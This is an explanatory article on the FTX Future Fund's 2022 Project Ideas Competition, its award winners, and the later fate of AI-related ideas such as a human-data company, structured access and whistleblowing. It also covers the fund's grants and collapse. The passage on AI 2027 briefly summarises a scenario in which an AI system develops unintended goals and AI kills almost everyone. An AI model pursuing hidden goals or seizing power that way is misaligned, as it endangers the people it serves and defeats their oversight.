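# The FTX Future Fund's 2022 Project Ideas Competition and What Became of Its Ideas

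## How the contest worked and which ideas won

The FTX Future Fund's Project Ideas Competition ran from 28 February to 7 March 2022. The fund, a philanthropic body that opened on the same day as the contest, offered $5,000 for any project idea it liked enough to put on its website. It received close to 1,000 entries. Six won the full prize and fifteen more won a smaller one. The fund stopped operating that November, when FTX, the cryptocurrency company whose fortune backed it, went bankrupt.

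### The fund

That company was FTX, an exchange on which customers traded digital currencies. Beckstead, leopold and colleagues wrote in *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) that FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, set out at age 20 to "earn to give", meaning to make as much money as he could and give all of it to charity. He provided most of the FTX Foundation's money, and Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh also made major contributions. The Future Fund was the part of the foundation that made grants and investments to improve humanity's long-term prospects.

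Earning to give is a practice of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find and act on the ways of doing the most good. Many in the movement also accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermists worry most about existential risks, events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, because the loss would extend to everyone who might have lived afterwards. Engineered pandemics and advanced AI are the usual examples.

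Nick Beckstead ran the fund, with Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and the philosopher Will MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism. They planned to distribute at least $100 million in 2022 and thought they could in principle distribute $1 billion. They were especially keen on what they called massively scalable projects, which could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year productively. People in effective altruism already used the word "megaproject" for a project that could grow to spend $100 million or more a year.

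The team had no specialist staff for any of its fields. Its stated goal for the year was to test ways of giving away money on a large scale. Anyone could apply for a grant through an open call until 21 March. The fund also ran a regranting programme, in which it gave outside individuals budgets to recommend grants from and screened their choices. The team was also considering offering large prizes and recruiting founders itself. The ideas contest was a small experiment compared with these.

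### The ideas list

At its launch, the fund published a list of projects it said it would be excited to help start. CryptoPotato, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that there were over 37 and highlighted two, on demographic decline and alternative voting systems. Each entry had a title, a heading taken from the fund's areas of interest, and about a paragraph of text. In a June 2022 progress report, the Future Fund (2022) sorted its grants under ten of these areas: artificial intelligence, biorisk and recovery from catastrophe, economic growth, effective altruism, empowering exceptional people, epistemic institutions (bodies that help a society know things), great power relations, research that can help us improve, space governance, and values and reflective processes.

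A typical entry described a gap and then an organisation that might fill it. "Early detection center" said that new pathogens spread far before anyone notices them. It proposed a system that would take samples from wastewater or travellers and sequence all the genetic material in them, to catch unknown pathogens as well as known ones. "Talent search" proposed finding gifted adolescents in poor countries and paying for their education. Another entry proposed that donors be given a way to buy coal mines and retire them, partly because survivors of a collapse might need easily reached coal to industrialise again.

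AI had its own heading, and the launch post listed its safe development first among the fund's interests. A reader asked whether the order meant anything. Beckstead said it did not and that the team disagreed about priorities, though its interest in AI and biological risks was more robust than its interest in economic growth. When the Future Fund announced prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million in September 2022 for work that tested its assumptions about AI, it called AI the development most likely to "dramatically alter the trajectory of humanity" this century.

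### The rules

The Future Fund (2022) posted the rules on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Entrants could post each idea there as a separate comment or submit it through a private form. All entries had to follow the format of the list, and the fund gave the early detection center as a model. Entrants could add an argument for their idea if they thought the case for it was not obvious.

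The fund offered $5,000 for a winning idea, with more for exceptional ones, and promised to credit the author on its website. It might pay only part of the prize for an improvement to an idea already on its list, an idea that several people proposed, or one that needed more work from the fund. The rules set no criteria beyond the fund's liking an idea, and left all decisions to its sole discretion. Winners did not have to carry out their ideas, and an entry did not count as a grant application.

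The fund said it ran the contest to find good additions to its list and to try out prizes as a way to "jumpstart creative ideas". *Open Thread 214* on Astral Codex Ten, a widely read blog, shared the offer with readers beyond the forum. In *Awards for the Future Fund's Project Ideas Competition*, Beckstead (2022) reported that the team received about twice as many proposals as it had expected, and that the contest post drew more than twice as many comments as any other post in the forum's history.

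### The awards

Beckstead named the winners in a post on 24 March. After the deadline, the team had decided to add honourable mentions, worth $1,000 each, for ideas it wanted to reward but did not plan to put on the list. The table shows the areas given by the authors or the fund; a dash means the entry had none of the fund's headings.

| Author | Idea | Area | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| gavintaylor | Infrastructure to support independent researchers | Epistemic institutions; exceptional people | $5,000 |
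| Name redacted | EA content translation service | Effective altruism | $5,000 |
| Mackenzie Arnold | Regulatory failsafe for catastrophic biorisks | Biorisk | $5,000 |
| Marc-Everin Carauleanu | Datasets for AI alignment research | AI | $5,000 |
| Elizabeth Barnes | High-quality human data | AI | $5,000 |
| Mark Xu | Detailed stories about the future | AI | $5,000 |
| Fin Moorhouse | A list of EA projects (separate award) | – | $5,000 |
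| agnode | Free expert encyclopedias for every subject | Epistemic institutions | $1,000 |
| JacksonWagner | Archives built to last for centuries | Biorisk and recovery | $1,000 |
| JanBrauner | Research on cognitive enhancement | Values; economic growth | $1,000 |
| Jared Mueller | EA academic communities in Africa, Asia and Latin America | – | $1,000 |
| Kat Woods | Translating EA content at scale | – | $1,000 |
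| Keiran Harris | Betting exchange for debates between individuals | – | $1,000 |
| Lennart Stern and John Halstead | Paying countries to spend more on clean-energy research | – | $1,000 |
| MaxG | Do-it-yourself pathogen monitoring stations | Biorisk and recovery | $1,000 |
| Nicholas Schiefer | Special economic zones near the United States | – | $1,000 |
| Pablo | Retrospective grant evaluations | Research that can help us improve | $1,000 |
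| RoryFenton | Global campaign to eliminate lead | Economic growth | $1,000 |
| Rumtin Sepasspour | Whistleblowing mechanism for existential risks | – | $1,000 |
| RyanCarey | EA coworking spaces at scale | Effective altruism | $1,000 |
| Toby Shevlane | Tools for structured access to powerful AI systems | – | $1,000 |
| Zdgroff | Advocacy for digital minds | AI; values; effective altruism | $1,000 |

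About 0.6% of entries won the full prize and about 2% won anything. At face value, the awards total $50,000: $30,000 for the six winners, $15,000 for the honourable mentions and $5,000 for Moorhouse. Moorhouse's list impressed the team, although its format did not suit the website and its suggestions made more sense addressed to the EA community. The total is about $50 per entry, and 0.05% of the minimum the fund planned to distribute that year.

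It is hard to tell what separated the two classes. Two people proposed translating EA writing into other languages, and one got $5,000 while the other got $1,000, with no reason given in the post. Carauleanu and Barnes both proposed organisations that would supply data for AI alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend). Each won the full prize, although Beckstead expected to list only one of the two ideas or some mixture of them. He wrote that the winning ideas would be posted soon, often in modified form. It is uncertain whether all of them were, and in what wording.

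Readers with experience of such projects raised doubts at once. Jan Kulveit argued that translation services and coworking spaces could do harm if one central office ran them for the whole world. He thought new countries lacked competent local groups, which a translated book does not create. He pointed to Japan, where *Doing Good Better*, MacAskill's introduction to EA, had sold respectably without much of a movement following. He preferred to fund groups that already functioned. Ryan Carey, whose entry mentioned up to 100 towns and cities, replied that places with competent local people were multiplying fast and that shared management would free organisers' time. Sebastian Schwiecker had not yet filled the small EA office he had set up in Berlin, and he guessed that fewer than ten cities could use a bigger one.

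### What the organisers concluded

The team added five to ten ideas, as it had guessed it would, but was surprised by how little was new. No entry seemed exceptional enough to earn more than $5,000, and the team already knew most of the ideas it liked. These were useful mainly because they reminded the team of a project it had forgotten or explained one clearly. This is perhaps less surprising than Beckstead found it, because the contest mainly reached a community whose discussions the team already followed, and entrants had one week, which is rarely long enough to work out an idea they didn't already have.

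Beckstead also said that a specific approach to a problem was far more useful than a call for research on it. The team wanted a reason why the market had not already supplied what an entry proposed, and it was unimpressed by a common type of entry that offered effective altruists a service they could simply buy. It also hoped for projects that did more than promote EA or longtermism. Barnes's entry explicitly addressed the market question by arguing that existing data companies did not fully serve alignment researchers. The translation service won despite fitting the last preference badly.

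In March the team was glad to have tried the contest, but it had taken a lot of work and they were undecided about repeating it. James Lucassen, a forum user, suggested in April that the fund take ideas all year round, since an open drop-box would cost it almost nothing. In its June progress report, the fund wrote that the contest and three web forms had given "less useful information than we hoped". People could use the forms to recommend a grant, recommend a prize or express interest in working with the fund. The report does not discuss the contest separately. The fund discontinued the forms. By then it was most excited about regranting, which had turned up many opportunities it would not otherwise have known about.

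### Votes, vetting and feedback

Forum users can vote comments up or down, and the resulting score, called karma, is a rough check on the fund's choices. Two days after the announcement, Greg Colbourn compared the fund's choices with their karma. His comparison covers only the ideas that people had posted publicly, which were three of the six winners and nine of the fifteen honourable mentions.

| Public entries | Mean karma | Lowest karma |
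|---|---|---|
| 3 winners | 20 | 18 |
| 9 honourable mentions | 39 | 16 |
| 21 highest-scoring entries | 52 | 38 |
| 100 highest-scoring entries | 31 | 18 |

Eight of the nine honourable mentions, which earned $1,000 each, were among the 75 entries that voters scored highest, and four were in the top eleven. None of the three winners, which the fund chose for its list, was in the top 75. With only three winners, their absence could easily be chance. It could also follow from the purpose of the contest, because a popular idea would add nothing to the fund's page if the fund already had it or thought someone else should pursue it.

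Karma is a poor measure here, as Colbourn acknowledged. Early comments had more time to gather votes, and well-known authors may attract more of them. During the contest, Nathan Young asked the forum to hide the scores and shuffle the entries, arguing that most people do not read to the bottom. At one point the entry with the most votes was also the oldest.

Colbourn offered another explanation, that the private entries were generally better. The award counts alone do not support this, because the number of private entries is unknown. The contest post had 723 comments by late March, many of them replies to other comments. If there were 1,000 entries in all, private entries, with nine awards, had a higher success rate than public entries, with twelve, only if more than about 570 of the comments were entries. If half the comments were replies, private entries would have had the lower rate.

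A forum user called weeatquince, who ran a team at Charity Entrepreneurship that collected and ranked ideas for new organisations, asked how much sorting and checking lay behind the fund's list. The answer mattered to anyone deciding how closely to follow the list when starting a project. weeatquince asked whether an idea on it was likely to be among the best 100 longtermist projects or the best 10,000, and guessed the best 2,500, meaning that one could, with some time, write down that many ideas without it being obvious which were better. Voting reform, for instance, touches only a small part of how governments reach decisions.

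Linch, another forum user, doubted that the list should be read as a ranking. Linch's reasoning was that the best individual projects would probably resemble each other, "like 10 extremely similar AI alignment proposals", so anyone compiling a useful list would give up some quality for variety. That is a fair reason not to expect a strict ranking, but it doesn't show how carefully the fund had examined each entry.

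The fund's review of the ideas seems not to have gone deep. According to the launch post, the team might still have to prioritise among the projects. The team of four chose the winners in 17 days, which meant handling about sixty entries a day while more than 1,700 grant applications were also arriving. In one case, a single forum post led the fund to reverse a choice. Beckstead, in *All of Nick_Beckstead's Comments + Replies*, thanked the poster and reported that the fund had taken the project off its page. Willingness to change course is a virtue in a funder, but the removal also suggests that some entries went up before anyone had looked hard for objections.

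Entrants had little way of learning what the fund thought of their ideas. Peter Slattery, who had submitted several, counted at least twenty good ones in the contest and wanted the fund to mark more of them as promising, even with just a line of comment. He argued that people who gave up work or leisure time and heard nothing would be less willing to do it again, and that no one should assume entrants would pursue their ideas without feedback or a prospect of money. The fund faced the same complaint about its open call. Beckstead agreed that feedback has major benefits but said that writing detailed answers to more than 1,600 rejected applicants would reduce the team's output for the year. A commenter familiar with TripleByte, a company that had interviewed job candidates on a large scale, said it used a less laborious method, giving everyone feedback assembled largely from prewritten text.

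### Telling influence from coincidence

Many of the ideas were already in circulation, so a later project that resembles a contest entry may not have come from it. A link counts as documented only if there is evidence that the contest or the ideas list shaped the project or led to its funding, such as a founder's account or a grant record that refers to an entry. If there is no such evidence, a project that carries out the same idea counts as a parallel development.

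When RoryFenton's proposal on lead poisoning won an honourable mention, a reader pointed out that the Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP) already worked on the problem. Fenton knew of LEEP but had no connection with it, and had in mind a campaign of around $100 million a year. Clare Donaldson of LEEP replied that its team, then the equivalent of three full-time staff, would also be excited by a campaign of that size and hoped to expand significantly that year. LEEP's later work cannot be credited to the contest without evidence that the contest changed its plans or brought it money.

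One commenter on the Future Fund (2022) contest page responded to an entry about health and productivity services for people in important jobs. The commenter had meant to propose something similar and was launching it as a project called Better, so by their own account they had the idea before the discussion.

The fund also announced the winners too late to prompt applications to its open call, which had closed three days earlier, on 21 March. In June, the fund had no plans to hold another in the next couple of months. Someone inspired by a newly listed idea would have had to find a regrantor, interest the fund's staff directly, or raise the money elsewhere.

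## The prize-winning ideas about AI and what became of them

Only one later project has a documented link to the contest's prize-winning AI ideas. In the summer of 2022, with backing from regrantors, two recent graduates looked into founding the kind of company that Elizabeth Barnes and Marc-Everin Carauleanu had proposed, which would supply human-made data to alignment researchers. The other four ideas concerned realistic stories about the future, structured access to AI models, whistleblowing and digital minds. All four have counterparts today, but these seem to have arisen independently of the contest.

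### The case for a human data company

AI companies train language models partly on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for instance, people compare a model's answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Barnes, an alignment researcher, argued that most proposals for aligning advanced AI would need harder judgements than these. People might have to decide whether a criticism of an argument was sound, break a difficult question into easier ones, or examine the output of interpretability tools, which partly show what happens inside a model.

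Barnes wanted a startup that put quality ahead of cost, followed complicated instructions and worked fast enough for researchers to revise an experiment as they went. Some alignment teams were managing their own contractors instead of relying on data companies such as Surge AI and Scale AI, so a better supplier would free up top researchers' time. The startup could also prepare for "crunch time", when a safety team might suddenly need a lot of reliable checking.

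In the entry, Barnes predicted that AI labs would pay more for data as they spent more on computing power to train each model, and that more capable models would need more sophisticated data to improve at all. Barnes also thought that if good human data became easier to get, relative to computing power, companies would have more reason to improve their products by aligning them better instead of making them bigger.

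Carauleanu's proposal was broader, covering training data for any promising alignment project. He hoped the datasets would do for alignment what ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, had done for computer vision. He thought more machine learning researchers might take up alignment if the data were already available.

### The attempt to found it

Barnes looked for founders at an effective altruism conference in London in April 2022. Six people, including Carauleanu, spent seven weeks working out who should lead the project and settled on Rudolf Laine and Matt Putz. In *Why we're not founding a human-data-for-alignment org*, L Rudolf L and Putz (2022) named the contest as one source of the idea and said that grants from Future Fund regrantors had paid for their time. This documents a link to the contest, but the contest deserves only part of the credit, because Barnes had promoted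 the idea before it and recruited people for the project in person afterwards.

The pair interviewed about 15 alignment researchers. They first asked about the biggest obstacles in each person's work, without mentioning data, and then asked what the person had already done about data problems. People readily praise ideas they would never pay for, so asking about past behaviour is more informative than asking whether a new service sounds useful.

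The researchers did have trouble with data. One person at OpenAI estimated that about 60% of the effort on WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web, went into collecting data. Another researcher's team would have paid roughly three times what it was paying for much better feedback. But that researcher had not yet worked with Surge, and most researchers who had were fairly happy with it. Someone at Redwood Research, an alignment organisation, thought a new company could probably do better than Surge, though not easily.

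Much of the trouble also came simply from working with people, who are slower and messier than code. One OpenAI researcher found that explaining an idea reliably to contractors was often more work than doing the task. A supplier that understood alignment might have reduced that work, but judging by the interviews, researchers learned what they wanted by repeatedly revising their instructions, which is hard to outsource.

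L Rudolf L and Putz found three possible first projects, including one for Ought, a research organisation that spent about 15 hours a week gathering data. They saw no path from these projects to a large organisation and decided to stop. Even at around the 90th to 95th percentile of outcomes, they imagined a team of about ten people after five years.

Barnes welcomed the news that Surge was mostly meeting researchers' needs. Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher whose group was trying out Surge, agreed with the decision but said the idea had looked extremely promising given what the public could have known that spring. The post by L Rudolf L and Putz led the fund to take the project off its list on 3 October. Bowman's comment partly defends the fund for having listed it. Still, it took only about 15 conversations to change that assessment, and the fund could have paid for those before recommending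 the project to founders.

### The data industry since then

Barnes was right that the market would grow. The largest suppliers now have revenues or valuations in the billions of dollars.

| Company | Revenue | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | Over $1 billion (2024) | $24 billion (2025) |
| Scale AI | $870 million (2024) | Over $29 billion (June 2025) |
| Mercor | $614 million (first half of 2026) | $20 billion (November 2026) |

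The 2024 revenues come from Vinn and Hu (2025), who reported for Reuters that Surge was profitable and had never raised outside capital. Surge was then in early talks to raise up to $1 billion at a valuation above $15 billion. Quartz later gave the $24 billion valuation in an article on new billionaires. Scale's valuation follows from Meta's purchase of a 49% stake for about $15 billion, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Scale was valued at $7 billion when L Rudolf L and Putz surveyed the competition in 2022.

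Mercor began in 2023, after the contest, with a hiring tool and later moved into training data. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, announced that it had raised $750 million at the valuation in the table. Its revenue figure comes from a financial document that The Information obtained and 茄子 (2026) summarised in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Mercor also advertises a higher figure, an annual rate of $2 billion, which is its June 2026 revenue multiplied by twelve. Smaller suppliers have also raised money. Deutscher (2026), in *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*, reported one such round in September.

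The data has also become more sophisticated, as Barnes expected. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, who include lawyers, doctors and researchers with doctorates. The figures do not show whether Barnes's explanation is right, however. Labs may be paying more because training runs cost more, but they also have far more money than in 2022 and want new kinds of data. *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026) described one new kind, simulated versions of office programs such as Excel and Slack in which AI agents practise tasks.

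That example also casts doubt on Barnes's hope that better data services would steer the field towards alignment. Foody writes that labs want models that do "economically valuable work". About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on. Some of the data they buy surely makes models better behaved, but the sales figures don't separate it from data that only makes models more capable.

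### Did alignment research still need a charity?

The industry did not need donors to get started. Surge passed $1 billion in yearly revenue without outside investors. The general market also seems to serve safety teams, at least at the largest labs. The data hackers stole from Mercor in March 2026 included records showing how Anthropic labels its safety data.

L Rudolf L and Putz considered serving the whole market, but they thought Surge and others would be hard to beat and worried about speeding up AI capabilities. They may have been too pessimistic about the commercial prospects, since Mercor started a year later and became enormous. But Mercor's success does not show that they misjudged the smaller business of working only for alignment researchers, which would have turned away most of the customers who made Mercor large.

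It is less clear whether alignment researchers outside the big labs now have what Barnes described. In a comment on the 2022 decision, Barnes explained that quality mattered mainly as a threshold, because complex schemes, such as having people work with a tool that searches for a model's failures, cannot run unless the workers reliably read and follow the instructions. A market that supplies doctors and lawyers has probably passed that threshold, but a small nonprofit bidding against OpenAI for the same experts may not be able to afford them.

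A commercial supplier also doesn't promise to be available at crunch time, and Scale's position changed quickly after its deal with Meta. Google, Scale's largest customer, had set aside $200 million for its services in 2025, but after the deal it planned to leave and opened talks with competitors, according to Verdict. CRN's *Scale AI Layoffs Hit 14 Percent Of Staff After Meta's $14.8B Investment* reported that Scale laid off 200 people, about 14% of its staff, a month after Meta announced its investment. When L Rudolf L and Putz weighed the value of a backup supplier, they put the chance of losing the best provider at perhaps 10% and expected the next best to be adequate. Google's ability to turn to other suppliers fits that view.

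Shallow Review's *Data quality for alignment* estimates that the equivalent of 20 to 50 full-time staff are still trying to get more reliable signals from human raters. 80,000 Hours' career guide *Data collection for AI alignment* mentions founding an organisation like Barnes's as an option, but warns about the 2022 attempt. However, a new charity is an indirect way to help researchers who only lack money for data. L Rudolf L and Putz argued that donors should fund alignment groups and let them buy what they need, and the growth of the industry has strengthened that argument.

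### Detailed stories about the future

Mark Xu asked for stories, as specific and realistic as possible, about how the present turns into the future. They should follow current technological trends and show several technologies coexisting in a global economy. Xu hoped they would help people feel, not just understand abstractly, that this might be the most important century.

The best-known story of this kind is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. They wrote it one period at a time, asking at each step what would happen next, then discarded the first version and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies, and published forecasts of computing power and AI progress to support the plot.

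In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its programming in early 2027 and uses AI to speed up its own research. China steals one of its models. By the end of the year, OpenBrain has AI far beyond human ability and has discovered that one of its systems has goals nobody intended. The story has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing ahead and AI kills almost everyone by 2030. In the other, it slows down and builds safer systems, which leave a small group of people with extraordinary power.

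Kokotajlo and his co-authors have changed their dates several times. His median estimate for AI of this kind was already 2028 when the scenario appeared. In December 2025 the group released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its April model had, and in spring 2026 they brought their estimates forward again. The most disputed events in the scenario are set in 2027, so nobody can yet say how accurate it was.

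Critics have disputed both the forecast's dates and its account of how AI would affect the world. The blogger titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), showed that one of the forecast's main curves reached infinity within a few years almost regardless of AI's starting capability, so the early date depended heavily on the choice of curve. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that businesses and institutions adopt new technology slowly, so the effects of even very capable AI would take decades to spread. Their argument bears on Xu's request for a realistic global economy, because *AI 2027* mostly follows one company and two governments.

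Writing a forecast as a story also has a drawback, because each added detail makes the story more vivid but less likely to come true as a whole. Xu wanted the vividness, and *AI 2027* succeeded by that standard, since US Vice President JD Vance said he had read it. But its readers may be less cautious than they should be about treating it as a forecast.

There is no evidence that Xu's entry led to any of this. Kokotajlo had published a similar year-by-year story, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, six months before the contest. Alexander writes Astral Codex Ten, the blog that had advertised the contest, but that doesn't mean the entry influenced the scenario.

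### Structured access

Toby Shevlane received an honourable mention for proposing a fellowship for engineers to build open-source tools for structured access. This approach falls between releasing a model and keeping it secret. Outsiders can use and study the model, but within limits that prevent misuse and leaks. OpenAI's paid online access to GPT-3 was an early example. Shevlane thought researchers could safely have more freedom than it allowed, and that labs didn't offer this partly because the tools were missing.

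Outside testers now have a recognised role. The UK's AI Security Institute examines some leading models before release, under voluntary agreements, and has published its testing software for anyone to use. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to use independent evaluators in many cases. The US government has funded the National Deep Inference Fabric, which lets academics run experiments on the inner workings of large models over the internet.

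However, the academic service works on models that developers have already published, so it does not solve the problem of studying secret ones. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that evaluators who can only send a model questions will miss flaws they could find by inspecting or retraining it. Companies still largely decide who gets deeper access. Shevlane had described the approach in a paper before the contest, and there is no sign that the award led to the later arrangements.

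### Whistleblowing

Rumtin Sepasspour asked what employees should do if they saw their company building artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) without safety measures. Government officials might face the same choice if their government was greatly increasing the risk. Either could lose their career by speaking up. Sepasspour proposed legal support, a clear way to make a disclosure effective, and financial compensation. The compensation might matter most in authoritarian countries, where it could be very large relative to a salary.

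Legal protection for AI whistleblowers has grown since then, but payment has not. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, and requires the larger developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The EU opened a confidential channel for reports about AI in November 2025, and its general whistleblower law was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026. None of these measures offers a reward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers a share of large penalties, but only for violations of securities law.

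A dispute at OpenAI shows how much can fall outside these rules. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. The three reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

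If Korbak's account is right, SB 53 may be of little help. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with power to act, but not to private evaluators. This gap matters for structured access, which depends on conversations between a lab's staff and outside testers.

The push for legal protection has a more obvious origin than Sepasspour's entry. In 2024, former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, publicly objected to exit agreements that restricted criticism of the company.

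### Advocacy for digital minds

Zach Freitas-Groff, who entered as Zdgroff, proposed an organisation to protect digital minds, meaning AI systems that might be conscious or able to suffer. It could lobby companies, write duties towards sentient programs into corporate charters, or seek constitutional changes that would base personhood on sentience. Freitas-Groff expected that research on how to recognise digital suffering would have to come first. Some of this research was under way. In a reply to Beckstead's announcement, the Sentience Institute said that it focused its research on digital minds and had already published papers on them.

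Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that works on the possible welfare of AI systems, started in 2024. That year Anthropic hired Kyle Fish to work on AI welfare, and in 2025 it announced a research programme on the subject. It then gave some of its Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, and promised to preserve the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of its publicly released models. These steps are voluntary, and it remains deeply uncertain whether the models have any welfare to protect. The legal side of the proposal has met resistance, and in 2024 Utah passed a law against granting legal personhood to AI.

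The people involved overlap more than the projects do. In a winning entry on biorisk, Mackenzie Arnold thanks a Kyle Fish for discussing the idea, which is unrelated to digital minds. Freitas-Groff went on to work at Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and helped open a funding round for work on digital sentience in 2025. That is better evidence of Freitas-Groff's lasting interest in the subject than of any effect of the $1,000 award.

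## Projects the Future Fund paid for, and what the collapse did to them

The contest prizes rewarded ideas, so anyone who wanted to carry one out still needed a grant. By June 2022 the Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. It credited its ideas list with shaping a few of them, but the two it named came from ideas listed before the contest added any. When FTX collapsed that November, grantees lost money the fund had promised them, and many who had already been paid later had to return some or all of the money.

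### Where the money went

In its June report, the Future Fund broke down its spending by how each grant had reached it. The averages below are calculated from the fund's rounded totals.

| Route | Grants | Amount | Average | AI grants | AI amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 | 60 | $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | $390,000 | 15 | $5 million |
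| Staff-led | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million | 1 | $5 million |
| All | 262 | $132 million | $500,000 | 76 | $20 million |

More than half the money went to 25 projects that the staff found themselves. Longview Philanthropy got $15 million to grant to others, the Centre for Effective Altruism got about $14 million for conferences, student groups and websites, and the fund invested $10 million in HelixNano, a company developing a vaccine against all variants of Covid-19. The fund didn't count these grants among its tests of new ways of giving, and it thought the best of these projects would mostly have been funded anyway.

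AI accounted for 29% of the grants but only 15% of the money, less than either effective altruism ($34 million) or biorisk ($30 million). Most of the AI grants were regrants, many of them small. For example, Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for AI safety research, and a nine-week summer programme in machine learning safety received up to $490,000 for as many as 100 students. Ought received a much larger regrant of $5 million to build Elicit, a research assistant that runs on a language model.

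### Grants that came from the ideas list

Applicants to the open call could read the ideas list before they applied. The fund named two projects that it thought the list had played a major role in shaping, and mentioned "a couple of other cases". Apollo Academic Surveys received $250,000 to collect the views of academics in many fields and publish them free online, an idea the list called "expert polling for everything". Good Judgment, a forecasting company, proposed to predict how charts on Our World in Data, a website of long-run statistics, would continue. It published those forecasts in early 2023, some reaching a century ahead.

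Both links are documented. A funder has some incentive to see its own influence in the projects it supports, but the fund was frank about its disappointments in the same report, including how few founders from outside effective altruism the open call had attracted. However, the links are to the original list, not to the contest.

A regrantor also recommended $2 million to launch the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, whose forecasters would work on Our World in Data charts and explain their estimates. The fund therefore paid for much the same idea twice. Comparing the two teams' forecasts could have been useful, but the fund did not say it had planned this.

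Three other grants resembled entries on the list. SecureBio received $1.2 million to hire staff to work on better protective equipment, an early warning system for pathogens and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. The warning system sounds much like the list's early detection center. But a group of biologists that included Kevin Esvelt, SecureBio's co-founder, had proposed sequencing wastewater for this purpose in 2021, so the fund may have taken the idea from them. SecureBio has since built up a wastewater sequencing programme and also tests whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon.

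Manifold Markets, a website where people bet play money on future events, launched before the Future Fund did and received a $1 million investment from it through a regrantor. Manifold survived the collapse and started Manifest, an annual festival for people interested in prediction markets. Manifund, a charity that grew out of Manifold, began its own regranting programme in 2023. That programme was arguably influenced more by the fund's methods than Manifold was by the ideas list.

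Ray Amjad's grant is the hardest to classify. Amjad received $300,000 to start an organisation to find top young students around the world and connect them with support, which closely matches "Talent search" on the list. The fund mentioned the application as an ambitious proposal it might not otherwise have considered, but didn't name it among the projects the list had shaped. The list may still have shaped it, since the fund didn't name every such project.

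None of the grants the fund described in June was for Gavin Taylor's winning idea, infrastructure for independent researchers, or for Mackenzie Arnold's, a regulatory failsafe against biological catastrophes. Regrantors did support more than 30 people who were developing skills or changing careers, including some who did independent research, but these grants built nothing that other independent researchers could share.

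The grant closest to Arnold's idea was $175,000 for Braden Leach, a recent law graduate, to work on biosecurity at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. A regrantor contacted Leach after reading his paper on the Biological Weapons Convention, so the grant clearly came from the paper rather than the contest. The fund approved it within 24 hours, in time for Leach to turn down a law firm. The fund described only a few dozen of its 262 grants, so it may have made a smaller one for either winning idea without describing it.

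### The resignation and the unpaid grants

The fund's team resigned on Thursday 10 November 2022, according to *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022). In their statement, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind the fund. They expected the fund to be unable to honour many grants it had committed to. They gave grantees an email address and promised to answer questions as private individuals.

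FTX and most of its affiliates filed for bankruptcy the next day, according to the Delaware Bankruptcy Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law and Order*. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from FTX's customers to cover losses at Alameda Research, his trading firm. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, and he is serving a 25-year sentence.

Some grantees had made plans that depended on money they never received. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*, which summarised reporting by Reuters, described a doctoral student in the philosophy of computer science who had to leave Cambridge. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism, invited longtermists who had lost Future Fund money to apply for its funding instead. Its lawyers also prepared guidance for charities affected by the bankruptcy.

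### Who had to pay the money back

People who had received their grants worried that they might have to return them. A bankruptcy estate, which gathers what is left of a company for its creditors, can claw back some payments the company made before it failed. In February 2023 FTX told recipients of its payments to return them by the end of the month, although it did not mention the Future Fund's grantees directly. Some researchers tried to repay their grants before anyone could order them to, according to a summary by the American Bankruptcy Institute.

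Section 548 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a bankrupt company's estate recover gifts made in the two years before the bankruptcy if the company intended to defraud its creditors, or if it was insolvent and got too little in return. The fund was less than nine months old when FTX failed, so all its grants fell within that period. The Deep Dive described clawbacks as covering the 90 days before a bankruptcy, but that limit generally applies when a company has paid some creditors ahead of others. A grantee's good faith is a defence only if the grantee also gave the company something of value, which charities rarely do. The estate had until November 2024 to bring claims.

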